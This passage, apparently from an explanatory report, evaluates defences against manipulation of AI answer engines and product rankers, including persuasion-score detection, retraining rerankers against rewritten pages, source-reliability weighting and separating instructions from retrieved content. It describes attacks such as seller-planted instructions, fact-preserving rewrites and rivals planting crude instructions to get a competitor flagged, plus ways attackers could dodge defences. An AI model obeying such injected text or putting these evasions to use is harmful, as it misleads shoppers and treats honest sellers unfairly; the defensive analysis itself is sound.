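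The method assumes that planted documents are a minority, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens as more are planted. An attacker could also copy a legitimate page and change one fact, so the copy keeps its links to the other pages.

They tested wrong answers, not product promotion, and a seller's page is less isolated. Even with planted text, the Dune's page is still a shoe listing, like the other candidates. SCI-Defense originally compared candidates too, but in the opposite way, treating unusual similarity to rival pages as a warning sign. Most attacked pages weren't unusually similar to their rivals, so adding this signal made the system miss attacks that the persuasion score alone would have caught. Yu and colleagues dropped the signal after the system blocked 348 of the 467 successful attacks with it and 449 without it.

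### Retraining the ranker against rewritten pages

Li and colleagues proposed GEO Defender, a defence that acts on both the reranker and the generator. It targets the fact-preserving rewrites that AutoGEO and six similar methods produce.

The first stage adds a small trainable module to a frozen reranker. For each document *d* and query *q*, training adjusts a correction:

$$r(q,d) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d \mid q)}$$

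where π is the document's share of the reranker's total preference among the ten candidates. If a page's share falls from 0.20 to 0.05, its correction is −1.39. Training pushes the correction for a rewritten page below that of its own original and below that of another honest page on the subject. It also pushes the two honest pages toward equal corrections, so that their order stays as it was. The training data came from only 12 queries and three rewriting methods.

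In the second stage, a language model writes rules on which sources to keep, treat with suspicion or filter out. It develops them by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or discarded good sources. The generator receives these rules with every query.

Averaged over five models, the share of answers that cited the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. On GPT-5.5, the rules alone lowered this share to 10%, about the same as the retrained reranker alone, but the model also cited fewer honest sources. Both stages together lowered the share to 5%. A plain warning in the prompt lowered the five-model average only to 47%. On GPT-5.5, the warning also reduced citations of honest sources from 90% to 72% of their level when no page had been rewritten.

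The defence also worked on four rewriting methods it had not been trained on, though less consistently on two of them. Li and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it, such as a publisher who runs AutoGEO again on the defended engine to learn new rules.

Another problem is that GEO Defender puts rewritten pages at a disadvantage instead of only cancelling the advantage of rewriting. The reranker passes on five of ten candidates, so a randomly chosen page would reach the generator half the time. After the defence, only 6% of answers cite the rewritten page, although rewriting did not change its facts. Li and colleagues call these rewrites malicious, but a publisher who used the same tool to make an honest page clearer would produce the same text. Their measure of harm to honest sources covers only the nine pages that nobody had rewritten.

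### Weighting pages by source

A ranker can also give less weight to less trusted sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's similarity to the query by a fixed reliability value, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog with a similarity of 0.9 would tie with a government page with a similarity of 0.5.

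A test of this method used 120 health documents, ten of them planted with misleading claims, and ten queries. The planted documents' share of the top five results fell from 0.32 to 0.28 (from 16 of 50 places to 14), though it rose on two queries.

Even this small gain came under favourable conditions, because every planted document carried a low-trust label. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon note that an attacker who gives false text a trusted label avoids the penalty. On the open web, an attacker can do much the same by posting on a site that engines already cite.

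### Training models to keep instructions and content apart

Injected instructions work partly because nothing in the prompt reliably separates the seller's text from the shop's. Developers can reserve special tokens to mark where the operator's instructions end and the documents begin, and delete those tokens from incoming documents so that sellers can't type them. The markers have no effect until the model learns to act on them, so developers then fine-tune it on examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response continues the operator's task.

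Martinez recommends that answer engines separate instructions from retrieved content, but cites no test of this on a ranker. The evidence from rankers is indirect. Flan-T5 resists injected instructions, though nobody has shown why. The two larger Claude models in Paeng's earbud test recognized an instruction and marked the product down for it. A model trained only to ignore the instruction would instead judge the product on the rest of its page.

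Separation would also fail to stop the strongest attacks. CORE did far better than the injected instruction in the Queensland pipeline test, and its text contains no command for the reranker to ignore. It compares products and gives reasons to buy one, which is the kind of information a shop wants its reranker to use.

### What false alarms cost small publishers

At SCI-Defense's false-positive rate of 1.2%, a shop with 40,000 honest pages would demote about 480 of them. A brand with 500 listings would have about six demoted and might not notice, but a seller with a single listing would have its whole catalog demoted if the system flagged it.

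The errors also affect some kinds of documents more than others. When Yu and colleagues removed the score for appeals to authority, false positives dropped from 1.2% to 0.5% and the system caught just as many CORE attacks. Honest sellers who list several certifications or endorsements are therefore probably the most likely to be flagged, and little-known makers need such endorsements more than famous ones do. Tamber and Lin's second classifier wrongly flagged informal writing most often, and reliability weights halve a blog's score regardless of its content.

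Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalize small publishers who describe their products legitimately, while a loose one favours whoever can publish the most. He recommends judging a defence by the attacks it stops, its false positives, and its effect on competition and the diversity of sources.

Yu and colleagues want human reviewers to check flags, and their system records the reason for each flag so that sellers can appeal. If attacks are rare, reviewers would have many false alarms to read. If one page in a thousand were attacked, the Queensland guard would flag 29 honest pages in the shoe shop for every attacked one.

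Demoting whole pages also lets rivals use the attack that Paeng described, because a review containing a crude instruction could get the Tarn's page flagged. The shop could avoid this by deleting the suspicious passage and ranking the rest, like the filter that Vo and colleagues tested. That works when the planted text is a separate passage, but not when someone has rewritten the whole page.
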